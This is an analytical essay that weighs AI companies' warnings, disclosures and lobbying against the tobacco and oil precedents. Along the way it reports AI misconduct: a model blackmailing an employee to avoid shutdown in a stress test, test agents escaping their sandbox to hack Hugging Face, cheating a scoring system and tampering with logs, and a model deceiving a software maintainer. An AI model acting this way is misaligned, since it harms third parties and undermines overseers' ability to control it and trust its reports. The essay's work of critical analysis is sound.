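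In the tobacco case, researchers had already measured the harm. Doll and Hill were counting patients who had cancer, and in 2014 the Surgeon General estimated that smoking and second-hand smoke had killed about 20 million Americans since 1964. The evidence of harm from oil was weaker at first, because Exxon's scientists wrote their best-known memos before anyone could detect the warming they predicted. It became stronger in 1995, when the IPCC reported a human influence on the climate, two years before Mobil's run of advertisements.

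Private knowledge and public denial are the strongest evidence of dishonesty when the same organisation had both and the knowledge came first. This is why Swarup was right to insist on separating Exxon from Mobil. A company that denied a danger in 1954 and discovered it in 1970 was wrong in 1954, but it became dishonest only if it kept denying the danger after 1970. It also matters who in the company knew. A warning from one chemist does not prove that the directors knew of the danger, but a memo by the company's chief lawyer or a briefing to its top managers comes close to proving it.

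In 1963 Brown & Williamson's general counsel wrote that nicotine is addictive. In April 1994 the company's chief executive, Thomas Sandefur, told Congress under oath that he believed it was not. Without documents showing who wrote what and when, critics of the cigarette makers could have pointed only to a motive and a pattern of convenient statements, and the companies could have replied that they sincerely disagreed.

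## What AI developers know and what they disclose

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Two weeks later he, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By contrast, Thomas Sandefur of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson would not concede that nicotine was addictive when he testified to Congress in 1994.

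This seems to refute premise T2, that the firm denies or hides the harm, but most of the evidence against AI developers concerns their silence about particular findings, accidents and safeguard weaknesses.

### Public warnings and published tests

AI developers also publish unflattering evidence about their own products. In one stress test, Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an email account at a made-up company. Claude found emails showing that the company was about to shut it down, and that the one employee who could prevent this was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic said almost all the popular models it tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail, and that Claude stopped after Anthropic made some changes, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

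Amodei made the cigarette comparison himself in a November 2025 interview for CBS's 60 Minutes. He said AI companies had to talk about what could go wrong, or they could end up like the cigarette or opioid companies, which knew of dangers but didn't talk about them or prevent them.

Disclosing a danger gives customers and governments a chance to respond, but it does not make the product safer. Cigarette packets in the United States have carried health warnings since 1966, and the companies went on selling a lethal product.

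Anthropic chooses what to disclose. At the time of Amodei's interview, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety. Amodei replied to critics who call Anthropic's approach "safety theater" that people can verify some of its claims now, while others will depend on the future. Outsiders can repeat a blackmail test on a commercially available model, but they cannot rule out selective reporting because they don't know how many other tests Anthropic ran but did not disclose.

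### Measured harms and uncertain forecasts

According to premise T1, the firm knows of the harm. AI developers know some things about their products much better than others.

When AI developers warn of extinction, they are expressing beliefs. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no measurements to base this on. Exxon's scientists were also forecasting, but they had a physical model, gave a range of temperatures and could compare their results with those of outside researchers. Nobody has a comparable model of how likely people are to lose control of AI. If Altman sounds less worried now than in 2015, he may have changed his mind about an open question, and he would be dishonest only if his private view had stayed the same.

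Harm to users is closer to the tobacco case because a company can try to measure it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that came to 1.2 million people. The figure does not show that ChatGPT made any of them suicidal, since any group that large includes some suicidal people. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to compare them with similar people who did not use a chatbot, much as Doll and Hill compared lung cancer patients with other patients. OpenAI's conversation records would make such a study much easier. If OpenAI ran one, found harm and kept the result secret, T1 and T2 would both be true in the original tobacco sense.

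Developers also know how their models behave in tests. In August 2026, after a serious incident, OpenAI wrote that its models were now "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems unless sufficient safeguards stopped them. Its models had just done this. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) quotes the statement at greater length. But human extinction would take many further steps, and knowing about the incident doesn't mean OpenAI knows those steps would follow.

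A company's openness about extinction risk is weak evidence that it will be open about failed tests or suicides linked to its products. Admitting that a product harmed a named person last month could lead to a lawsuit, whereas a warning that AI might one day end the world gives no particular person grounds to sue.

### Reports of suppressed research

In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for research papers on "sensitive topics". A senior manager had told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on content recommendation systems, the software that picks what people see on sites like YouTube. The manager added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. Asking for a positive tone is milder than ordering researchers to withhold a result, but readers of the finished paper could not see what the review had changed.

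Microsoft said too little about the failures of its new chatbot, Bing Chat, in 2023. That February, the chatbot threatened several users and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft could hardly have denied the behaviour, because users had posted it online. It said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and limited their length, but it did not publish a detailed investigation of what had gone wrong in the model's training or testing. This left the public without an explanation that might also have helped other developers.

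The most detailed reports concern OpenAI's economists. In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy. Four people familiar with the matter told WIRED anonymously that the change had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, described in a farewell message a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", eWeek reported in *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Cunningham joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to Gizmodo.

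OpenAI disputed this account, saying that it had only widened the team's scope and that its economists rigorously analyze disruption as well as benefits. After Cunningham left, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. He did not tell staff to avoid hard subjects. In the passage that Briefly quotes, he reasoned that because OpenAI is "not just a research institution" but also the company that puts AI into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes.

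The memo can be read innocently to mean that a company should fix the problems it causes. But a rule that researchers may raise a problem only once they have a solution would delay bad news more than good news, even if nobody intended that. The public evidence does not show whether OpenAI applied such a rule. The anonymous sources also have not produced a specific paper that OpenAI suppressed, so outsiders cannot compare its findings with what the company was telling the public.

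Complaints about publishing at OpenAI go back further and also concern catastrophic risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish work on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability in all areas. He also said the communications staff had gained influence. Two months later Miles Brundage, who led the company's AGI Readiness team, left after disagreements, including over limits on what he could publish. Fortune (2024) noted that others at OpenAI had faced similar problems before him.

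These people were in a position to know, and several of them independently describe the same pressure. They also had grievances, and none has produced anything like Addison Yeaman's memo on nicotine. Their accounts make it likely that OpenAI's commercial interests affected what it published, but do not establish that it knew of a specific harm and hid it.

### How the companies reported the 2026 incidents

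In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a long task by itself. The incident was a good test of disclosure because it embarrassed OpenAI and much of the evidence was on OpenAI's own computers.

OpenAI announced later that month that its models were responsible. It promised a technical report but set no date, and at a press event on 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, dodged questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, urged OpenAI to show "radical transparency" and release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A coalition of 15 states also demanded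 answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, described two earlier episodes. In May, agents had used internal software in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. In early July, agents compromised the same software and caused an outage. A company intent on concealment would have left these episodes out, because they help a plaintiff argue that it should have foreseen the attack.

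OpenAI also let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research. They published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been using an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on OpenAI's test. They then worked together for days on tricking the scoring system, and tried to tamper with logs. Willison (2026), a software developer who had followed OpenAI's own account, thought the scale was the biggest revelation.

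The investigators therefore told the public important things that OpenAI had not. This is evidence that OpenAI's own account was not a full disclosure, although OpenAI had invited the investigators. OpenAI also kept some control over what they could find and publish, because it decided which days counted as part of the incident and could redact the report. Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

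METR itself has called for more thorough investigations than this one. It wants independent researchers to establish what safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people, and whether the bad behaviour came from a specific round of training, according to The Decoder. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. No AI developer has yet agreed to anything comparable to a US airliner crash investigation, which a federal agency conducts without the airline setting its limits.

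Less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked into three other companies during testing, CBS News reported. It is unclear from the timing whether Anthropic would have disclosed this if OpenAI had not made its announcement first.

In a separate test that July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and some safeguards off. The model attacked a real software project and used deception against its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. In October 2026 it published its investigation and reported that the model attacked just as often when told that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. Anthropic published its own assessment and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

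That conduct is very different from the Tobacco Institute's. But Anthropic could not have kept the episode quiet anyway, because the government had run the test and held the evidence. Such a check works only when outsiders have access to the models, which they do not always get. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the *Financial Times* reported that the British institute had no access to a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release. The British government responded that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and other developers.

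### What the lawsuits allege

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, without their usual protections, in an environment with known kinds of weakness. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

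Both accounts could be true. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable company would have expected it, whether or not the company involved did. Proving that the attack was foreseeable would show that OpenAI was careless, which is less than T1 requires. The earlier episodes matter here, especially how OpenAI's staff interpreted them at the time. Engineers will almost certainly notice an outage, but they can repair it without realising that AI agents caused it.

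Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, not of denying that AI is dangerous. He cites its warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that it knew of the danger. OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. California says this was misleading because the company broke its own policies and continued despite evidence that its defences were inadequate. The closest parallel in the tobacco case is the "light" cigarette, which reassured smokers who had already heard that smoking was dangerous.

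California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Bonta, it then refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it also suggests that the whole industry knew about the problem.

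Florida's suit concerns the shootings and suicides in which ChatGPT allegedly played a part. Stan reports that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to hold Altman personally liable, so it matters what Altman himself knew. The Canadian province of British Columbia has brought a narrower claim over a mass shooting at a school, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. If OpenAI had seen a warning about a particular person, it would have known far more than that chatbots can be dangerous.

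These suits could produce the evidence that the tobacco accusation lacks. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, California could ask for internal messages about the May episode, the dates and details of the 80 incidents, and any warnings that engineers sent to executives. If the messages show that executives heard the test environment was unsafe and then assured the public it was secure, California would have evidence of private knowledge followed by public denial, the combination that was so damaging to the cigarette makers. Messages showing that staff had misunderstood the early signs would point to negligence instead.

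Lawsuits may also make companies less candid. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) observe that product liability depends on what a company knew and could foresee, so the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence against themselves. They expect company lawyers to push for milder warnings. The Tobacco Institute resisted admitting that nicotine was addictive for much the same reason. Courts could weaken this incentive by giving companies credit for their warnings and precautions, which VandeHei and Allen expect AI companies to cite in their defence.

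### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Some critics think the public warnings are no sign of honesty. Kayser-Bril points to March 2023, when Elon Musk and some other executives called for a pause on new language models and then did not pause. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time, and politicians had been concerned with problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. He argues that talk of catastrophe made those problems look small and let the companies present themselves as the only people able to control their creations. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives probably saw that the story worked and kept telling it, without needing a secret meeting like the one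 at the Plaza Hotel.

His chronology is consistent with a strategy, but also with sincere warnings that happened to suit the companies. The March letter is weak evidence because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign it, and Musk's failure to pause reveals little about their motives.

The computer scientist Cal Newport calls AI companies' warnings about the dangers of their own products "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their products may destroy the economy or the human species, they must stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they do not believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

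The companies would say he left out their actual position, that the danger is real but stopping alone would hand the lead to someone more reckless. Newport's Ford parody targets this excuse, which is suspiciously convenient. Exxon could have said that other companies would pump the oil. But even if the excuse is bad, it doesn't make the warnings insincere. A company that believes its warnings and builds the technology anyway may be reckless, but it is not hiding the danger.

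Others have made the charge about particular announcements. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Rogelberg's *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using a warning about AI-assisted hacking to manipulate legislators. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" in its marketing and gave too little attention to the ordinary harms of current AI.

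The companies with the most AI to sell mostly played down fears of extinction, which is evidence against the claim that such fears help sell AI. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called fears of an AI overlord overhyped, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared how AI works to how a microwave oven works. Musk was an exception, as was Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who signed the 2023 extinction statement.

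The executives who did warn of the risks also became more optimistic as their companies grew. Altman's September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction and named only one specific drawback, change in the labour market. A month later Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well AI could go. Someone using fear to sell a product would have had little reason to tone down the warnings just as the product was succeeding.

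This is a good reply to the claim that the whole industry benefits from such fears, but a weaker one to the charge against OpenAI or Anthropic. A start-up that needs attention and investors may gain from calling its technology powerful enough to end the world, while an established company has customers to reassure. Altman's record is consistent with his sincerely becoming more optimistic, but also with his dropping the alarming talk once he no longer needed it as a sales pitch. Anthropic has built its brand on safety, so unlike Nvidia, it has a commercial reason to talk about danger.

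Amodei's warnings had been fading, but in June 2026 he proposed mandatory third-party testing and said that governments should have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Such a law could stop Anthropic from selling its own products, so he risks more by proposing it than by giving a general warning. But it could also hurt less careful competitors more than Anthropic, so his motives remain unclear.

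The closest AI parallel to a tobacco executive's private worry comes from a company that played down the danger. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes how Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world. Two years later, he publicly called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. If he meant this, he was trying to quiet a warning he believed to be false, whereas the cigarette makers' own chemists had told them that the warnings about smoking were true.

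## Calls for more evidence before regulating AI

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed strict safety requirements on developers of the most advanced AI models. Zoe Lofgren and several other members of Congress opposed it in an open letter, saying there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, reported a sudden rise in demands for "evidence-based policy", many of them from critics of the bill who doubted that AI could be catastrophic.

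Cigarette makers also answered warnings by asking for more research. If AI companies are using the same method, two premises of the tobacco accusation hold for them: T3 (firms shape research to create doubt) and T4 (the doubt delays justified regulation). But people also ask for more evidence when they sincerely think a law is premature.

### The case against waiting

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the computer scientists Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that governments make strong evidence harder to get when they demand it before acting. They still call evidence indispensable to policy. Their argument begins with the claim that the existing evidence about AI gives a distorted picture.

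Companies choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on Bing Chat's threats. Some harms are also hard to measure. A developer can fairly easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but it may still express prejudice in subtler ways. Unprecedented accidents leave no evidence until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record made it easier for engineers to disregard safety warnings.

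Casper and colleagues also doubt that AI researchers look hard enough for harm. In 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019, researchers overwhelmingly stressed how well their systems performed and said little about users' rights or ethical principles. Companies do much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations that published the most papers in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

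A regulator who acts only on existing evidence will neglect whatever that evidence leaves out. To avoid this, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Not knowing enough about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels provide some of the missing information.

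Without process rules, companies have a reason to avoid finding out whether their products are dangerous. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses about engineers who report a possible design flaw by email, because an opposing lawyer may use the email in court. A company that follows this advice will have less evidence of danger in its files, so lawmakers who wait for that evidence before regulating will wait longer.

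This last step is persuasive and doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest, but the opening claim is weaker. Nearly all the distortions that Casper and colleagues list would make AI look safer than it is, but other distortions make it look more dangerous. Safety researchers design tests to provoke bad behaviour, as Anthropic did with its blackmail scenario, and alarming results are more newsworthy. The evidence is certainly incomplete, but the missing part could show that AI is either safer or more dangerous than it now appears. Process rules would be useful in either case, since a company can also report that it looked for a danger and did not find one.

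### Three similar quotations

Casper and colleagues also print three quotations with the subject blacked out and ask readers which came from the AI debate and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The one about AI is hard to pick out without the names and subjects. A cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965 wanted "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Fred Singer, a physicist who opposed action on climate change, wrote in 1990 that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Lofgren and her colleagues complained in their 2024 letter about AI of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks".

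This resemblance is weak evidence that Lofgren was insincere. By Bayes' rule,

odds of bad faith after hearing the request = odds before × P(request | bad faith) / P(request | good faith)

Suppose nine in ten insincere opponents of a rule ask for more evidence, and eight in ten sincere opponents do too. A listener who initially thinks an opponent is 50% likely to be insincere should raise that estimate to only about 53% after hearing the request.

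The choice of quotations also matters, because both historical speakers turned out to be wrong. After a British study suggested in 1998 that the MMR vaccine might cause autism, health officials sounded much like the doctor in 1965, but they were right to say that the evidence did not justify abandoning the vaccine.

The puzzle shows that politicians should not treat a call for more evidence as proof that the speaker is being scientific. Judging such a call requires knowing what evidence existed when it was made, and the blacked-out quotations hide that information.

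### Smoking in 1964, climate in 1990 and AI now

In 1965 the evidence that the doctor wanted already existed. The US Surgeon General had concluded the year before that smoking causes lung cancer.

Singer had a stronger case, because in 1990 scientists had not yet detected a human influence on the climate. But their models, even Exxon's, already projected at least some warming. The uncertainty was mostly about the size and timing of the change, so it gave governments no reason to think waiting would be safe.

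The evidence for some dangers of AI is stronger than for others. In January 2025, 96 experts led by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio published the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review inspired by the IPCC's. They found that AI was already causing harm through scams, non-consensual sexual images, child sexual abuse material, unreliable or biased output, and privacy violations. They found only partial evidence of large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI, and experts' predictions about these risks differed widely.

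Some of the evidence that was missing now exists. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, so hacking by AI is no longer hypothetical.

In the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cites, over half of the AI researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 10% or more. These were personal estimates of something that has never happened, whereas the Surgeon General's advisers in 1964 agreed on a result about smoking that other scientists could check.

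Lofgren's description of the evidence for mass casualties was therefore fair in 2024. Her position was closer to Singer's than to the doctor's. The warnings she rejected had less scientific support than climate warnings had in 1990, because nobody had a model that could put limits on the risk, and without one nobody could show that the risk was small.

### Why speculative estimates are a poor guide to costly rules

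Bommasani, Arora and fifteen other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* on 24 September 2024, days before Newsom's veto. They argued that lawmakers who pursue "highly committal" policy need strong evidence of the risks, because significant legislation passed without a clear understanding of them may do more harm than good. They also wanted governments to act in the meantime, and called for more transparency from developers and an early-warning system that would test models in the laboratory and track harm after release.

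They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. If a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner instructions that a search engine would find just as quickly, banning the chatbot takes it away from other users without protecting anyone. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz whom Casper and colleagues quote, thinks governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand these marginal risks. That condition is hard to meet because nobody can measure the marginal risk of a model that does not exist yet.

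Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, goes further in *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book he wrote with Sayash Kapoor. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, Narayanan and Kapoor write that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from AGI is not meaningful, since "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". They reject the precautionary principle and argue that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates.

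This argument has force. An insurer can estimate the risk of fire from past fires, and an astronomer can work out from an asteroid's orbit whether it will hit the Earth. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable evidence, yet the choice of forecaster could determine the policy. If missing the danger would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, then in the simple model of missed dangers and false alarms, a government should regulate when the probability of danger is above 5%. A forecaster who puts it at 20% would favour the rule and one who puts it at 1% would oppose it. Neither has a track record on such events, so the public could pay for an expensive rule on the basis of a guess.

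But a government that leaves AI alone is also guessing, because it acts as though the danger were below the threshold. S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco who helped its campaign of delay and later repented, wrote that a demand for scientific proof is always "a formula for inaction and delay". He thought governments should do whatever is reasonable in the circumstances. The vaccine example shows that "always" is too strong, but he was right that governments often have to act without proof.

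The sceptics' argument is also much weaker when a rule would do little harm if it proved unnecessary. If a false alarm would do a thousandth as much harm as a missed danger, the probability of danger needed to justify the rule falls to about 0.1%, and both forecasters should support it. The model somewhat overstates the case for disclosure rules because it assumes that regulation removes the danger. Disclosure alone does not, but it can improve everyone's estimate of the danger.

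Casper and colleagues also criticized the 2024 statement for omitting the company ties of five of the seventeen researchers and giving only their academic affiliations. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang, Ion Stoica and Gaël Varoquaux had co-founded companies that AI regulation might affect. In October 2024 the group added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies.

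This was a lapse, because a policymaker might have read the statement differently if it had named the companies. Casper and colleagues call the ties "conveniently hidden", which suggests a motive they do not establish. Whether such ties weaken the argument is a separate question. In July 2025 all seventeen and three others published a new version of their case that listed company ties. They also warned that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to hold back policy.

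### Does the industry shape the evidence?

AI companies have the connections they would need to influence research as cigarette makers did. Abdalla and Abdalla measured those connections in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. They established the funding histories of 148 computer scientists from all specialties, and 125 of them (84%) had at some time received a grant, student funding or pay from a large technology company. Of 17 position papers on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science*, 10 had at least one author with such a tie.

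These figures are very uncertain because Abdalla and Abdalla could not find out whether 118 of the 267 faculty had received direct company funding. Of the other 149, 52% had. The share of all 267 would be 29% if none of the 118 had received any, and 73% if all of them had.

Company money can also shift a field's conclusions without corrupting anyone. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can fund honest scientists whose methods already favour it. Those scientists then publish more, rise to senior positions and review other people's work. Cailin O'Connor also helped build the mathematical model of selective reporting.

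Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta, Facebook's owner. In a study of Facebook's benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 10% of the time. When Meta and outside academics studied the 2020 US election, they used a stricter standard that corrected for the number of effects tested. Votes for Donald Trump were 2.6% lower after people left the platform. The probability of a result that strong by chance alone was 1.5%, or 7.6% after the correction. The researchers judged the result not significant, though it would have met the standard used in the well-being study.

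The stricter standard was good practice, but a company could misuse it by applying it only to harms. However, Bak-Coleman and colleagues wrote a perspective article and took most of their examples from social media. They make a good case that AI developers could skew research in these ways, but a weaker case that developers have done so.

For T4, the influence also has to reach lawmakers. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, report on 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. In 15 of them, experts said that companies influenced policy through agenda-setting, or shaping what policymakers pay attention to. Advocacy came up in 13 and influence over academics in 10. Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none, whereas Andrew Ng complains that big developers want rules strict enough to block their rivals.

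Yet most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues count influence as capture only if the resulting policy goes against the public interest. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to say when a policy has failed the public. The sample was small and included no one then working for a developer of general-purpose models, because Wei and colleagues did not contact any. The interviewer also showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence, which may have prompted some answers.

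Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for mechanisms of regulatory capture, whether or not they led to a bad result. They listed 27, including lobbying, bribery and hyping a technology, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Experts had collected 25 of the articles while discussing the subject, and the other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around major AI summits and negotiations. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, so the total depends heavily on how the researchers chose the articles.

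The labelling also depends on judgement. Two people labelled each article, and before discussing their differences, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then agreed on a shared set of labels. Birhane and colleagues do not claim that any of the mechanisms changed a regulation.

They also recorded the arguments that went with these mechanisms. The most common, in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation, which they classified as a narrative that people use to justify capture. But people who sincerely believe that a rule would delay useful products also make this argument, and for some rules they are right. The classification doesn't establish whether the person making the argument was sincere or right.

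*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to testing whether companies flood regulators with favourable science. US agencies generally have to invite written comments from the public before they issue a rule. The study used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI.

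Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses were not reliably more likely than others to cite their own work. A mix of 38 companies, universities, trade associations and civil society groups made 55% of all self-citations.

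Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. They add that the businesses' few citations conflict with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and they think those calls may be a delaying tactic. Their argument would be more convincing if they had shown that the companies asking for evidence were the ones that supplied so little. The number of citations also doesn't measure their quality or their effect on regulators. Companies can reach officials in other ways too, such as lobbying and testimony.

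None of these studies found anything like the tobacco industry's internal papers, but they drew on interviews, news articles and public comments, which are unlikely to reveal such material.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules that would produce evidence without requiring lawmakers to agree on which risks are real. Among other things, developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government, let outsiders assess the risks, and report serious incidents. By Casper and colleagues' count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 rules and partly adopted five, while the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

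Bommasani and colleagues had asked for some of the same things in 2024, including reports of harm after release and perhaps a register of capable models. Casper and colleagues object that the proposal left the role of regulators vague and that one of its milestones, a classification of AI risks, arguably existed already. The objection matters because a call for further study places no burden on a company, unlike a duty to disclose, which may place a heavy one. Still, unlike the cigarette makers, who fought to reveal less, both groups want developers to reveal more.

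California then tried to turn this common ground into policy. In June 2025, after taking comments on a draft, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Their group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, described its approach as "trust but verify". The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders check their claims, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Li and Liang, two of the researchers with undisclosed company ties in 2024, belonged to the group. Their participation is evidence that the 2024 statement was not merely a delaying tactic.

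Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise safety concerns. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December.

Opponents of disclosure rules say the rules burden developers and lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that the biggest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. If disclosure does lead to stricter regulation, they add, it will be because lawmakers found the information persuasive. That is a good answer as long as the information is balanced. A law that makes companies report every failure, but not how often their systems work safely, could give lawmakers the same kind of one-sided picture a propagandist would.

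Companies may also disclose as little as they can. SB 53 was in force during the Hugging Face attack, but California's attorney general still had to subpoena OpenAI.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 delayed its disclosure requirements by about a year, until SB 53 introduced similar ones. The demand for evidence was only part of the reason for the veto, since Newsom cited various flaws in the bill, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. SB 53 left out some of SB 1047's stricter requirements. Whether California was wrong to drop them depends on how dangerous the most advanced models are, and in 2024 neither side had the evidence to settle that.

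## How dangerous nuclear power was and what its decline cost

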